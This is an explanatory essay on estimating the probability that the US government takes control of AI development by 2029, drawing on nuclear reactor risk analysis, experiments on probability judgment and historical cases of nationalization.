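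A shared cause can also distort a single path, because a path needs both a trigger and a response. Suppose now that a war would lead to state control 56 percent of the time under tension and 26 percent of the time in calm. Across all periods this averages 35 percent, the figure in the table, and 35 percent of an 8 percent chance of war is 2.8 percent. But most wars would start in tense periods, when the government is also readiest to act. Working out the two conditions separately gives

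0.30 × 0.20 × 0.56 + 0.70 × 0.0286 × 0.26 = 3.9%

The probability of this path is almost 40 percent higher than it first appeared. A forecaster can avoid this error by asking how the government would respond when a war is likely to break out, rather than in an average year. In this example, the estimate is then 49 percent instead of 35 percent.

### How nuclear engineers deal with shared causes

Engineers met the same problem in estimating the chance of a nuclear accident. In the mid-1960s a contractor for the US Atomic Energy Commission put the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident at between one in a hundred million and one in ten quadrillion a year. Bartel (2016) calls these figures impossibly optimistic in the history *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*. The commission traced much of the error to common-cause accidents, in which several parts fail for the same reason, as when two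 pumps break down because of the same bad maintenance.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was the first full-scale attempt to do better. More than 50 people worked on it for three years under Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at MIT. The analysis starts with initiating events, such as a broken pipe or the loss of outside power. An event tree then traces what could happen after each one, including whether the reactor shuts down, whether the emergency pumps start and whether the containment building holds. Each branch has a probability, and multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of its outcome. A fault tree starts with a failure and works back through the combinations of smaller failures that could have caused it.

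Both kinds of tree suit a forecast of state control. In an event tree, the triggers are the initiating events. A tree for a rival's breakthrough would branch on whether the military makes new demands, whether the companies agree to them, and whether Congress or a court blocks the demands if the companies refuse. Drawing it would reveal the chain from A to D, which would help forecasters avoid counting it twice. A fault tree would start with a government in control of AI development and work backward through the ways it could have gained that control, which is a good way to find paths missing from the list.

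*Fault Trees, Decision Trees, And Binary Decision Diagrams* (Jimenez-Roa, Heskes and Stoelinga, 2023) gives an example of a seal that fails if either of two combinations of faults occurs. One combination has a probability of one in a million and the other about three in a trillion, so adding them and subtracting the overlap gives almost exactly one in a million. The calculation assumes that the individual faults are independent, an assumption the paper lists among the weaknesses of fault trees.

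The beta-factor model is the simplest way to relax that assumption. In this model, a fixed share of each part's failures, called beta, comes from a cause that disables all the similar parts at once. Suppose the more likely combination consists of two parts that each fail one time in a thousand. If they fail independently, both fail one time in a million. With a beta of 10 percent, a shared cause disables both one time in ten thousand, which makes the seal about a hundred times more likely to fail.

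Shared causes therefore make a reactor accident much more likely, because an accident usually requires several safeguards to fail together, but they slightly lower the total chance of state control, because only one path has to succeed. Within a path, though, a government may have to get past several obstacles, and a shared cause makes it more likely that all of them fail, as with a reactor's safeguards. Suppose a seizure succeeds only if Congress, the courts and the companies all fail to stop it, and each fails 30 percent of the time. If they are independent, all three fail 2.7 percent of the time. If half of each one's failures come from a shared cause, such as a national emergency in which nobody wants to obstruct the president, the figure is about 15 percent. Estimating a response probability by multiplying the separate failure rates is therefore likely to give a number that is far too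 low.

### What went wrong in the Reactor Safety Study

The study's handling of shared causes drew some of the harshest criticism in the official review, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978). One of the review's examples is the study's estimate of the chance that three neighboring control rods would fail together. Control rods stop the nuclear chain reaction when they slide into the core. A single rod failed about one time in ten thousand, so if rods failed independently, three would fail together about one time in a trillion. For an upper limit, the study in effect did a beta-factor calculation. It assumed that in 1 percent of cases where one rod fails, all of them do, which gives one in a million.

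The upper limit was a million times the lower. The study took their geometric mean, one in a billion, as its estimate. An ordinary average would have been about 500 times higher. The reviewers wrote that "the degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind." They considered the lower limit absurd and thought a range would have been better than a single number. They also preferred a later estimate by the commission's staff, who had found a real case, a German reactor with a faulty shutdown system, in 659 reactor-years of experience. The staff's figure for the failure of a shutdown system was four to five times the study's.

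A forecaster of state control can follow the advice about ranges. If tension has a 30 percent chance of being high and affects all paths alike, the total for the illustrative table ranges from 13.4 percent, if takeovers can happen only when tension is high, to 16.8 percent, if the paths never overlap. This range covers only uncertainty about how the paths depend on one another. Doubling or halving all the response probabilities changes the total much more.

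Lewis and colleagues called the method sound and urged the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to use it more widely, but they could not tell whether the study's overall estimate was too high or too low. They were sure, as Lewis explained in an interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and accepted that the peer review had been inadequate. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, from the power industry's research institute, argued that the results were most likely too pessimistic, and at worst too optimistic by a factor of less than four.

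Two months after the commission's statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident began with equipment failures and grew into a small loss of coolant, a type of accident that the study had found to be more important than most engineers believed. According to Bartel, Budnitz later said that the study had missed no important accident sequence. Its list of sequences therefore held up better than the early argument over its numbers might suggest. This is some encouragement for people who list triggers for state control of AI, though they can't inspect a future government the way engineers can inspect a reactor.

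### Where the comparison with reactors fails

*Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a national database of reactor failures to estimate how often two, three or more similar parts fail together. The database contains 164 common-cause events from 1997 to 2001 and 13 from 2017 to 2020. Ma, Zhang and colleagues worry that such failures are becoming too rare to support good estimates, and forecasters of state control over AI have even fewer cases to work from.

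The same database shows that the chance of pumps failing together depends on the cause. When motor-driven pumps failed to start, two failed together in about 1.1 percent of all cases but in 3.5 percent of cases with an environmental cause, such as debris or extreme temperature. Engineers use such figures when they put an observed failure into a risk model and recalculate the risk. Mosleh, Coyne and colleagues (2018) set out to give this practice a sound foundation in *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure*. The nuclear industry had objected that if the cause of a failure is known, the calculation shouldn't also include every other cause.

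This objection also applies to political news. If a company refuses a defense demand because rising tension has made the Pentagon's demands more extreme, the refusal is evidence that the other paths have become more likely too. But if it refuses because its founder has long opposed autonomous weapons, the forecaster learns little about the chance of a war or a rival's breakthrough. The forecaster has to find out why a trigger occurred before using it to revise the other rows.

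Political events also depend on deliberate choices, which can change in response to a forecast. Publishing a valve's failure rate doesn't change how the valve behaves, but a company that expects a takeover may offer concessions to prevent one, and an official may act early because everyone expects a crisis. The Reactor Safety Study left out sabotage, the part of its problem most like a government takeover. Lewis and colleagues agreed with this decision because nobody could estimate the probability of sabotage with any confidence. A takeover is somewhat easier to forecast, since governments usually debate their plans, need legal authority and leave records of earlier decisions, but it is just as deliberate, so the study's method should be applied to it with caution.

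The trees also treat every event as something that either happens or doesn't. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that fires fit this format badly, because some go out quickly and others spread. Wars and AI-enabled attacks vary just as much. Splitting a trigger into minor and major versions helps, as long as the forecaster doesn't count a war twice when it starts as minor and becomes major.

The reviewers accepted the use of personal judgment where data ran out. They compared it to racetrack odds, which match the results well over the long run because the people setting them have watched many races. They were most wary of judgments about events that nobody had experienced, such as the rupture of a reactor's pressure vessel. A forecaster may have seen how presidents respond to a war or a company's collapse, but no leading AI country's government has had to respond to a rival reaching superintelligence.

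### Adding time

A probability for the end of 2029 says nothing about when a takeover might come. The hazard rate does: it is the chance per unit of time that the event happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives the total hazard, which converts into a probability as follows:

P = 1 − exp(−total hazard)

Here exp is the exponential function. A combined probability of 15.7 percent corresponds to a total hazard of 0.171, or 0.057 a year if the hazard is constant for three years. The chance of a takeover in the first year is then 5.5 percent. The total hazard is larger than the probability because the hazard in later years applies only if no takeover has happened yet.

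The hazards of independent paths add up to the total hazard. When only the first takeover counts, statisticians call the paths competing risks, a term they also use for causes of death, since a patient who dies of heart disease can't later die of cancer. If the paths' hazards keep the same proportions throughout the period, each path's share of the total probability equals its share of the total hazard.

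| Path (illustrative figures) | Chance that the path would be enough by itself | Chance that it comes first |
|---|---|---|
| A: rival's breakthrough | 3.75% | 3.5% |
| B: attack or accident | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| C: war | 2.8% | 2.6% |
| D: defense refusal | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| E: financial failure | 2.25% | 2.1% |
| Residual path | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| Sum | 16.8% | 15.7% |

The figures in the second column are slightly higher than the amount by which ruling out each path would lower the total risk. For example, ruling out a rival's breakthrough would lower the total by 3.3 points rather than 3.5, because in a few cases another path would have led to a takeover later anyway.

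Assuming a constant hazard is convenient but often wrong. The Reactor Safety Study made this assumption when it analyzed a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry, a nuclear plant in Alabama, where the last four relief valves failed after five and a half hours. Taking that as the average time to failure, the study calculated a 63 percent chance that the valves would have failed sooner. But the valves worked by air pressure, and they failed because their shared tank had run out of air. Lewis and colleagues noted that, by the same reasoning, a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank would have about a 15 percent chance of going 500 miles on the next one.

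The hazard can also vary with the political calendar, which includes elections, budget deadlines and the expiry of laws. The United States elects a president in November 2028, and the winner takes office in January 2029. Suppose a forecaster thinks a takeover is less likely under the current administration than under its successor, and sets the hazard at 0.03 in 2027, 0.05 in 2028 and 0.09 in 2029. The total hazard is 0.17 and the probability of a takeover by the end of 2029 is 15.6 percent, almost the same as with a constant hazard. But the chance of a takeover in 2027 is 3.0 percent instead of 5.5. If there is no takeover in 2027 or 2028, the chance for 2029 is 8.6 percent instead of 5.5. Two forecasters can therefore agree on the probability for the whole period and still disagree about the probability for the next year.

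New AI capabilities can change the hazard abruptly, at a date nobody knows in advance. Suppose the hazard is 0.03 a year until some AI system can carry out a devastating cyberattack unaided, and 0.12 a year from then on. The probability of state control by the end of 2029 is 8.6 percent if that system never arrives, 20.1 percent if it arrives in the middle of 2028, and 23.7 percent if it arrives at the start of 2028. The overall estimate is the average of the probabilities for each possible date, weighted by how likely that date is. A good forecast of AI progress may therefore improve the estimate more than further study of presidential powers.

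Time without a takeover is also evidence, but it is usually weak. In the earlier example, tension is high with a probability of 30 percent. If the forecaster can't observe tension directly, a year without a takeover lowers that probability only to about 27 percent, because most tense years don't produce a takeover either. A forecaster who cuts the estimate sharply after one year without a takeover is probably overreacting, unless the triggers have become less likely.

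### Bayesian networks as the general form

A Bayesian network can represent chains, shared causes and the noisy-OR model together. It is a diagram in which each node stands for something uncertain, and an arrow runs from one node to another that depends on it directly. Each node has a probability for each of its possible outcomes, given every combination of outcomes of the nodes that point to it. To get the probability of a complete course of events, multiply the probabilities of the outcomes it includes, one from each node.

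A network for the illustrative example might have eight yes-or-no nodes: tension with China, the government's willingness to intervene, the five triggers, and state control. Arrows would run from tension to the rival's breakthrough, the war and the defense refusal, and from the breakthrough to the refusal. Willingness and all five triggers would point to state control. Without assumptions about which nodes are connected, the forecaster would need 255 probabilities. With these arrows, the forecaster would need 24 if the triggers combine by the noisy-OR rule. The response probability for the breakthrough should then cover only its direct effect, which lowers it from 15 percent in the earlier example to 12.6 percent, because the network already includes the chance that the breakthrough leads to state control through a refusal.

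Networks also make it easier to reason backward from effects to causes than a table of paths does. The triggers in the original table are independent, but learning that a takeover has happened links them. If we learn only that the government has taken control of AI development, the probability that a rival had made a breakthrough rises from 25 to 41 percent, because a breakthrough could have caused the takeover. If we then learn that a war had broken out, that probability falls to 29 percent, because the war could also explain the takeover. When past takeovers are used as evidence, a historical record that includes only takeovers can therefore make unrelated triggers look like substitutes for each other.

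Some models represent decisions separately from chance events. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) combines fault trees with influence diagrams, which are Bayesian networks with added nodes for decisions. Its decision nodes represent measures that people could take to reduce the risk. In a forecast of state control, the government's response is a chance event to an outside forecaster but a decision to the officials responsible for it. An official using the same network would want to compare the consequences of taking control with those of holding back, and would have little use for an estimate of the probability of taking control.

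A standard Bayesian network cannot contain loops, but political events often affect each other in both directions. For example, tension with China makes a US government takeover of AI development more likely, and a takeover would probably raise that tension. The usual solution is to give every year its own copy of each node, so that tension in 2027 affects the chance of state control in 2028, which affects tension in 2029. The forecaster must then supply many more probabilities, most of which can only come from judgment.

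## What experiments show about judging lists of possible causes

These models rely on a kind of judgment that psychologists have tested since the 1970s by asking people about lists of possible causes. The experiments are about cars, college majors and marbles rather than governments, but the tasks closely resemble filling in a table of triggers. People tend to give too little probability to causes missing from a list, and too much to causes they judge one at a time. But when they estimate by intuition the chance that at least one of several events will happen, they tend to guess too low.

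### Causes missing from the list

In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published an experiment about cars that won't start. They showed college students a fault tree with six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch. Two other groups saw trees with three of the six named branches removed. The instructions told everyone that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, report the average answers:

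| Cause of the failure | Full tree (93 people) | First shortened tree (29 people) | Second shortened tree (26 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | removed |
| Starting system | 19.5% | removed | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | removed | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | removed |
| Mischief | 5.1% | removed | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
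| What "all other" should have been | | 46.8% | 61.1% |

If the students had allowed for the missing branches, they would have added those branches' shares to "all other problems." In the first shortened tree, that category should have risen from 7.8 to 46.8 percent, but it rose to only 14 percent. The students gave most of the missing share to the causes still listed. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged starting failures less likely overall.

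The researchers repeated the test with car mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience. Mechanics who saw the first shortened tree gave "all other problems" 21.5 percent, but the answers of mechanics who saw the full tree implied 44.1 percent. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as laypeople. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41 percent of the missing share to "all other problems", while the students moved only 16 percent. But the two groups of mechanics had 13 and 16 members, so the difference may be partly luck. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still adjusted too little.

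Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people underestimate the causes missing from a fault tree. People may fail to think of the missing causes (availability), be unsure which causes belong under which branch (ambiguity), or trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important (credibility). The remedy depends on the explanation. A forecaster who can't think of other triggers needs someone else's list, while one who trusts the list too much needs a reminder that it is only illustrative.

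In the car experiments, the correct figure for "all other problems" was 2 to 3.3 times what people estimated. If the 3 percent residual path in the illustrative table is too low by the same factor, it should be 6 to 10 percent, which would raise the combined probability from 15.7 percent to between 18 and 22 percent. This is only a rough guide, because the researchers deliberately removed major causes from the lists, and nobody knows how much the five triggers leave out.

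The news may also affect which triggers get on the list. In another study that Slovic and colleagues describe, people estimated how often Americans died of 41 different causes. They thought homicide was about as common as death from stroke, which killed about 11 times as many people. Even after allowing for how common each cause really was, their estimates closely followed the number of deaths from each cause reported in two newspapers (correlations of 0.89 and 0.85), though the researchers note that newspapers may also be following their readers' interests. War and public disputes with the Pentagon make headlines more easily than soft nationalization, which advances through contracts and security rules. Forecasters may therefore remember the dramatic triggers and give the slow route to state control too little weight.

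### Why separately judged parts add up to too much

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) gives a general account of these effects. In standard probability theory, an event has the same probability however someone describes it. Tversky and Koehler proposed that people judge descriptions instead. Each description A has some amount of support, s(A), which is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A rather than the alternative B is

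P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

"Unpacking" a description means naming its parts, and it usually adds support. "Death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" usually seems more likely than "death from an accident", although both phrases cover the same deaths. This might happen because people take the named examples as a hint from the researchers. To test that explanation, Tversky and Koehler had each participant estimate how many couples in every hundred have a certain number of children, and the final digit of the participant's own phone number set that number. These digits couldn't be a hint from the researchers, but the estimates for all the digits still totaled more than 100 percent.

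The same thing happens when people judge one possibility against "everything else", because they don't think through all the alternatives it contains. Suppose four possibilities have equal support, and someone judging the first thinks of only half the support for the other three. That person gives the first possibility 1 / (1 + 0.5 × 3), or 40 percent. If they judge each of the others the same way, the total is 160 percent.

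Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, tested this on 115 people at Stanford University. They described college students who each majored in economics, political science, psychology or sociology, and named one course each student had taken. Participants judged the probability of each major separately, with the questions mixed up so that the four about the same student did not appear together. The four probabilities for each student should have added up to 100 percent, but only 7 of the 115 had totals of 100 percent or less.

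Totals were higher when the course was typical of all four majors, such as statistics, than when it was typical of none, such as modern physics. Koehler and colleagues call this the enhancement effect. They explain it by supposing that people neglect the alternatives more when the possibility in front of them has strong support. In their model, the share of the alternatives' support that comes to mind is

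w = 1 − b × s(A)

where b is a positive constant. If b is 0.1 and each of four possibilities has a support of 3, then w is 0.7 and the probabilities add up to 129 percent. If new evidence raises each support to 5, w falls to 0.5 and the total rises to 160 percent, even though the evidence favors none of the four over the others.

Alarming news about AI could have this effect on a list of triggers. A report that a new model can break into well-defended networks makes a rival's breakthrough, a disaster and a clash with the Pentagon all easier to imagine. Some of the resulting increase in the estimates may be justified, since a takeover may have become more likely. But if a forecaster is estimating which path would lead to a takeover first, evidence for one path should raise its probability partly by lowering the probabilities of the others. People who judge each path separately tend to miss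 this.

Experts make this error too. Koehler and colleagues cite earlier studies that found totals above 100 percent among physicians and options traders. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes exercises in which political experts imagined many detailed futures on questions such as whether Canada would break up. Afterward, the probabilities they gave to a complete set of mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100 percent. The effect was stronger among the experts Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas instead of one big theory and were usually the better forecasters. Because they were willing to take many possibilities seriously, they gave each one too high a probability. In 2018, David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami reported that intelligence analysts, including those trained in a standard method for weighing competing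 hypotheses, were also susceptible to unpacking effects.

The trigger column of the illustrative table totals 118 percent, which is not an example of this error because more than one trigger can occur. But the chances of each path leading to a takeover first, plus the chance of no takeover by the end of 2029, must add up to 100 percent.

Inflated estimates also have a larger effect in a table with two columns of judgments, because the two are multiplied. If a forecaster overstates every trigger probability and every response probability by a quarter, each path's probability becomes 56 percent too large. With the residual path unchanged, the combined probability would rise from 15.7 to 22.2 percent.

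Unpacking can also lower estimates. Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, report six studies in which extra detail often made an event seem less likely, especially when people already had the details in mind. A long description is harder to take in, and people seem to take that difficulty as a sign that the event is unlikely. An analyst who thinks about all five triggers every day may therefore respond to the list differently from a newcomer.

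### How the categories pull estimates toward equal shares

*Fault Trees* (2012, first published in 1978), by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, reports that people in the car experiments also gave a branch more weight when it was shown as two branches. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen studied the problem more generally in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005). They suggest that people start by giving every listed category the same probability, then adjust too little for what they know. The starting point is 50 percent each for two categories and 10 percent each for ten. People's answers therefore depend on how the question divides up the possibilities, which Fox and Clemen call partition dependence.

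Suppose a forecaster privately thinks that state control has a 15.7 percent chance, but the answer is a weighted average that gives 90 percent of the weight to this view and 10 percent to equal shares. The forecaster's answer then depends on the form:

| Categories on the form (illustrative figures) | Equal shares for state control | Forecaster's answer |
|---|---|---|
| One for state control, three for different outcomes without it | 25% | 16.6% |
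| One for state control, one for no state control | 50% | 19.1% |
| Six paths to state control, one for no state control | 86% | 22.7% |

A list of triggers usually looks like the last row. It describes state control in detail but covers the companies' continued independence in a single line. Independence could also take many forms. For example, Congress might pass a licensing law with narrow limits, the Pentagon might rely on several competing suppliers, or a court might block a seizure.

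Asking for a range instead of a single number doesn't solve this. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found the same dependence on categories when untrained people gave lower and upper probabilities. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* (2008) explores a way to reduce the bias. It models each answer as a combination of real support and a fixed pull toward equal shares, so subtracting one answer from another removes the pull if it is the same in both.

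In the illustrative example, war has a 2.6 percent chance of being the first path to lead to state control. Asked about this as a yes-or-no question, the same forecaster would answer 7.3 percent, because equal shares contribute 5 points. The forecaster would answer about 8.2 percent for a rival's breakthrough being the first path, and about 10.5 percent for the first path being either war or a breakthrough. Subtracting 8.2 from 10.5 gives 2.3 percentage points for war, which is much closer to 2.6 than the direct answer. The paper deals with continuous quantities rather than political events, so applying the method to triggers is an extrapolation. The method also requires answers precise enough for a two-point difference to be meaningful.

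### Why people also guess too low

In an experiment by the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel, people chose which of two events to bet on. One was drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red, which has a 50 percent chance. The other was drawing red at least once in seven tries from a bag with 10 percent red marbles, returning the marble each time, which has a 52 percent chance. People preferred the first bet. But when the

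alternative was drawing red seven times in a row from a bag with 90 percent red marbles, they preferred that to the 50 percent bet, although its chance is only 48 percent.

Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 article *Judgment Under Uncertainty* explains both mistakes by anchoring. People start from the chance of success on a single draw and don't move far enough from it. They therefore underestimate the chance of at least one success when each draw has a 10 percent chance, and overestimate the chance of an unbroken run when each has a 90 percent chance. The article applies this to complex systems such as nuclear reactors. These can fail if any one of many parts does, so people tend to underestimate the chance of failure.

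This is compatible with support theory because the two concern different steps. Bar-Hillel's participants knew the exact proportion of red marbles, so they could not inflate the chance of any single draw, but they made a mistake in combining the draws. Koehler's participants estimated the probability of each major themselves, and the researchers added up the estimates. Someone who guesses the total chance of a takeover by thinking of the most likely path and adding a little for the rest will probably guess too low. Someone who estimates each path in a table and combines the estimates with a formula avoids that mistake but will probably overestimate the chances of the listed paths.

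Using a list of triggers with a formula therefore mainly tends to produce overestimates. But a list also makes missing causes easy to forget, so the residual path gets too little probability. These errors partly cancel, but they may not be the same size. The illustrative table has only five triggers, so omission could matter as much as inflation. For a list of fifty detailed scenarios, inflation would be the bigger worry.

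Bar-Hillel's work on unbroken runs applies to individual paths to state control. The path from a rival's breakthrough to a company's refusal and then a takeover requires every step to happen, and people will probably overestimate its chance if they judge the story as a whole. Modeling the path step by step corrects for this.

### Drawing random futures from a list

A forecaster can also check a list by looking at the futures it implies. *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* (Kokotajlo, 2020) lists more than thirty developments that might occur before AGI, including a global economic collapse, a rush of national AI megaprojects and a convincing example of an AI system going wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo and Asya Bergal built a button that randomly selects which developments happen, based on the probability the user gives each one. Kokotajlo wanted a program to do this because people are probably bad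 at imagining random outcomes in the right proportions. After trying it, he concluded that the probabilities had probably been too high, because the futures they produced were "too crazy".

The button doesn't account for correlations, so it can produce combinations of developments that make little sense. Kokotajlo suggests redrawing silly results, or working in five-year steps and revising the probabilities after each one. But correlation doesn't change the expected number of events, so if the draws contain too many events on average, the probabilities are too high.

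Drawing 100 futures from the illustrative trigger table would produce, on average, about 25 with no trigger, 42 with one, 26 with two and 8 with three or more (these add up to 101 because of rounding). About 16 of the 100 would include a takeover. A forecaster could ask whether the chance of three or more triggers in about three years is really 8 percent. A forecaster who finds that absurdly high should lower the trigger probabilities or consider whether some triggers make others less likely.

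This check also relies on intuition, and Bar-Hillel's results suggest that people underestimate how often at least one of several unlikely events happens. If thirty independent developments each have a 10 percent chance, three will happen on average, and the chance that none happen is only about 4 percent. A correct list could therefore produce futures that feel too eventful. Kokotajlo's conclusion is plausible, but it rests on one person's reaction to one set of hasty guesses, so it is a reason to recheck those guesses rather than proof that they were wrong.

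### Which remedies help

Estimating the total before seeing a list helps with more than the residual path, because in the second car study the list changed people's estimates of the total as well as of the parts. Ideally, different people would estimate the total and the parts, since anyone who has just put the total at 10 percent will be tempted to make the parts agree with it.

Suppose the direct estimate is 10 percent and the table gives 15.7. The table's number may be higher because the list reminded the forecaster of real possibilities, in which case it is the better estimate, or because judging each path separately inflated it. Going through the rows can help show which explanation is right. If the forecaster had never considered a leading company's bankruptcy, row E is new information. If every row was familiar, inflation is more likely, though anchoring could still have made the direct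 estimate too low.

Regrouping the rows is an easy way to test for partition dependence. One group of forecasters could judge the six paths, while another judges three broader categories: foreign threats, domestic crises and everything else. A third group could get a form that describes several futures without state control as carefully as it describes the takeovers. If the totals differ by ten points, the layout accounts for much of the answer, and publishing the range of totals is more honest than choosing the total from one form. Forecasters should also make their ranges wider than feels natural. Slovic and colleagues report that when people gave ranges meant to contain the true value 98 percent of the time, the value fell outside those ranges 20 to 50 percent of the time.

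Rescaling, which means shrinking all the numbers until they fit a required total, has some experimental support. When Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami adjusted the intelligence analysts' probabilities to add up to 100 percent and then averaged them across analysts, the average error fell by 61 percent. But that exercise used a complete set of possible answers, and a list of triggers is incomplete. Shrinking the illustrative table from 15.7 to 10 percent would cut the probability of every path by almost 40 percent, including the residual path, which the car experiments suggest is already too small.

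When a forecaster's answers have to add up to 100 percent but don't, the estimate depends on how they are rescaled. Suppose a forecaster gives the six paths to a first takeover a total of 24 percent and gives "no takeover" 90 percent, which makes 114. Shrinking every answer in proportion puts the chance of a takeover at 21 percent. Subtracting all 14 excess points from the six paths, because the forecaster judged those separately and in detail, puts it at 10 percent. Support theory gives some reason to prefer the lower figure, but the omission studies give a reason to stay above it, so a forecaster who rescales should publish the original answers and explain the adjustment.

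## What history says about how often governments take control

Forecasters who distrust their intuition can start from the historical record. They choose a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to supply a starting frequency, and then adjust for what is different this time. Two such frequencies are relevant to AI, and people often confuse them. The first is how often governments have led the creation of a major technology. The second is how often a shock has led a government to take over an industry that private companies had built. The second is a closer match for the AI companies of 2026, but the first is easier to calculate.

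### Who led the creation of past technologies

Anderson-Samways and Delaney (2025), in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, collected 35 American innovations for a forecasting workshop and identified who led each one. They call a project government-led if the government both decides whether and when to start or stop development and acquires the finished product. This is narrower than state control, which would also include a case where officials could veto every training run but never received a copy of the model.

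| Reference class | What belongs in it | Government-led share |
|---|---|---|
| Megaprojects | Projects that cost more than 0.1% of US GDP | 78% |
| Ambitious science and engineering | Feasible technologies that a serious field was openly trying to build | 63% |
| Dual-use technologies | Technologies with both beneficial and harmful uses | 57% |
| General-purpose technologies | Technologies with many uses and effects across the economy | 40% |
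| Past AI systems | Historically significant American models with over 1,000 citations | 23% |

Advanced AI fits all five descriptions, so the starting frequency could be anything from 23 to 78 percent. When Anderson-Samways and Delaney treated the classes as equally informative, their statistical model gave 59 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 21 to 88 percent. The plain average of the five shares is 52 percent. The two figures differ because the model estimates how much each feature matters, then predicts the result for a technology that has all of them. A weighted average that gives past AI systems half the weight and splits the rest equally among the other four classes is 41 percent.

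One argument for that extra weight is that governments led most megaprojects partly because few companies could afford them, whereas private companies already pay for the largest AI training runs. But the early AI systems in the dataset were mostly research results with little military value, so their low share of government control may not last either.

An earlier count gave a much lower figure, 28 percent. It found that the US government controlled 7.7 of 27.5 technologies dating from 1886 to 2023, drawn from Anderson-Samways's research. The count gave partial credit where several organizations shared the work, and it defined control as making at least half of the important decisions about development and deployment. Part of the gap arises because the 35-innovation dataset leaves out technologies with foreign or international origins, such as the steam engine and antibiotics, and adds megaprojects.

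In the earlier count, the government's share was 35 percent during the world wars and the Cold War (5.4 of 15.5 cases) and 19 percent in peacetime (2.3 of 12). This is only weak evidence that rivalry with China would make government control more likely, because both shares would have been 28 percent if one wartime case and one peacetime case had gone the other way. The gap between expensive and cheaper technologies, 38 against 24 percent, is based on only three government-controlled cases among the expensive ones.

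Critics also objected to the coding. The count treats the airplane as private because the Wright brothers worked without the government, although American aircraft makers later built mainly for the military during the Second World War. It also treats the decoding of the human genome as outside US government control, although the government started and largely funded the American effort. By the same logic, AI would always count as private, because the inventors of neural networks had little government involvement. The reply was that nobody knows which stage of AGI development will matter most, so a mixture of stages is a fair approximation. That is reasonable for a rough average, but recoding the airplane and the genome alone would raise the share from 28 to 35 percent.

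These percentages have no deadline and assume that somebody builds the technology, so they are not the chance of state control by the end of 2029. They also mostly describe governments that organized a project or hired a contractor. In none of the 35 innovations did the government take over a private project midway and finish it in its own laboratory. Private companies already have the leading AI models, so the dataset is more useful for estimating whether Washington would start its own project than whether it would take over one of theirs.

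### Shocks that did and didn't lead to takeovers

Hanna's *A History of Nationalization in the United States 1917–2009* describes dozens of cases in which the federal government took ownership or control of private businesses. The table lists some of the best-known cases alongside similarly prominent shocks that didn't lead to a takeover.

| Shock | Industry or companies | Did the government take control? |
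|---|---|---|
| Entry into World War I, 1917 | Railroads | Yes, until 1920 |
| Great Depression, 1930s | Banks and manufacturers | No general takeover, but large public lending |
| Strike threat in the Korean War, 1952 | Steel | Yes, for eight weeks, until the Supreme Court ruled against it |
| Three Mile Island accident, 1979 | Nuclear power | No, but stricter safety regulation |
| September 11 attacks, 2001 | Airport screening | Yes |
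| September 11 attacks, 2001 | Airlines | No, but aid and loan guarantees |
| Financial crisis, 2008–09 | Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, AIG and General Motors | Yes |
| Financial crisis, 2008–09 | 707 banks | No, but new capital in return for mostly nonvoting shares |
| Deepwater Horizon oil spill, 2010 | Offshore drilling | No, but a temporary drilling ban and new regulators |
| SolarWinds hack, 2020 | Software | No, but new federal security requirements |
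| Colonial Pipeline ransomware attack, 2021 | Fuel pipelines | No, but compulsory security rules |

The railroads are probably the best precedent for state control of a vital private industry. They made up about a twelfth of the American economy. The government first tried to coordinate them through a wartime board, but some companies refused to cooperate and a strike was looming. President Wilson took control in December 1917 under a 1916 army spending law. Few owners fought the decision because they kept their property and received their average operating income from the previous three years, which many considered generous.

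It is hard to attribute this takeover to a single trigger, because the country was at war, the companies were in financial trouble, and some of them had defied the government. A historical frequency of takeovers during war includes mixed cases like this one, so it is closer to a conditional forecast than to a response probability and needs the same correction for the background chance.

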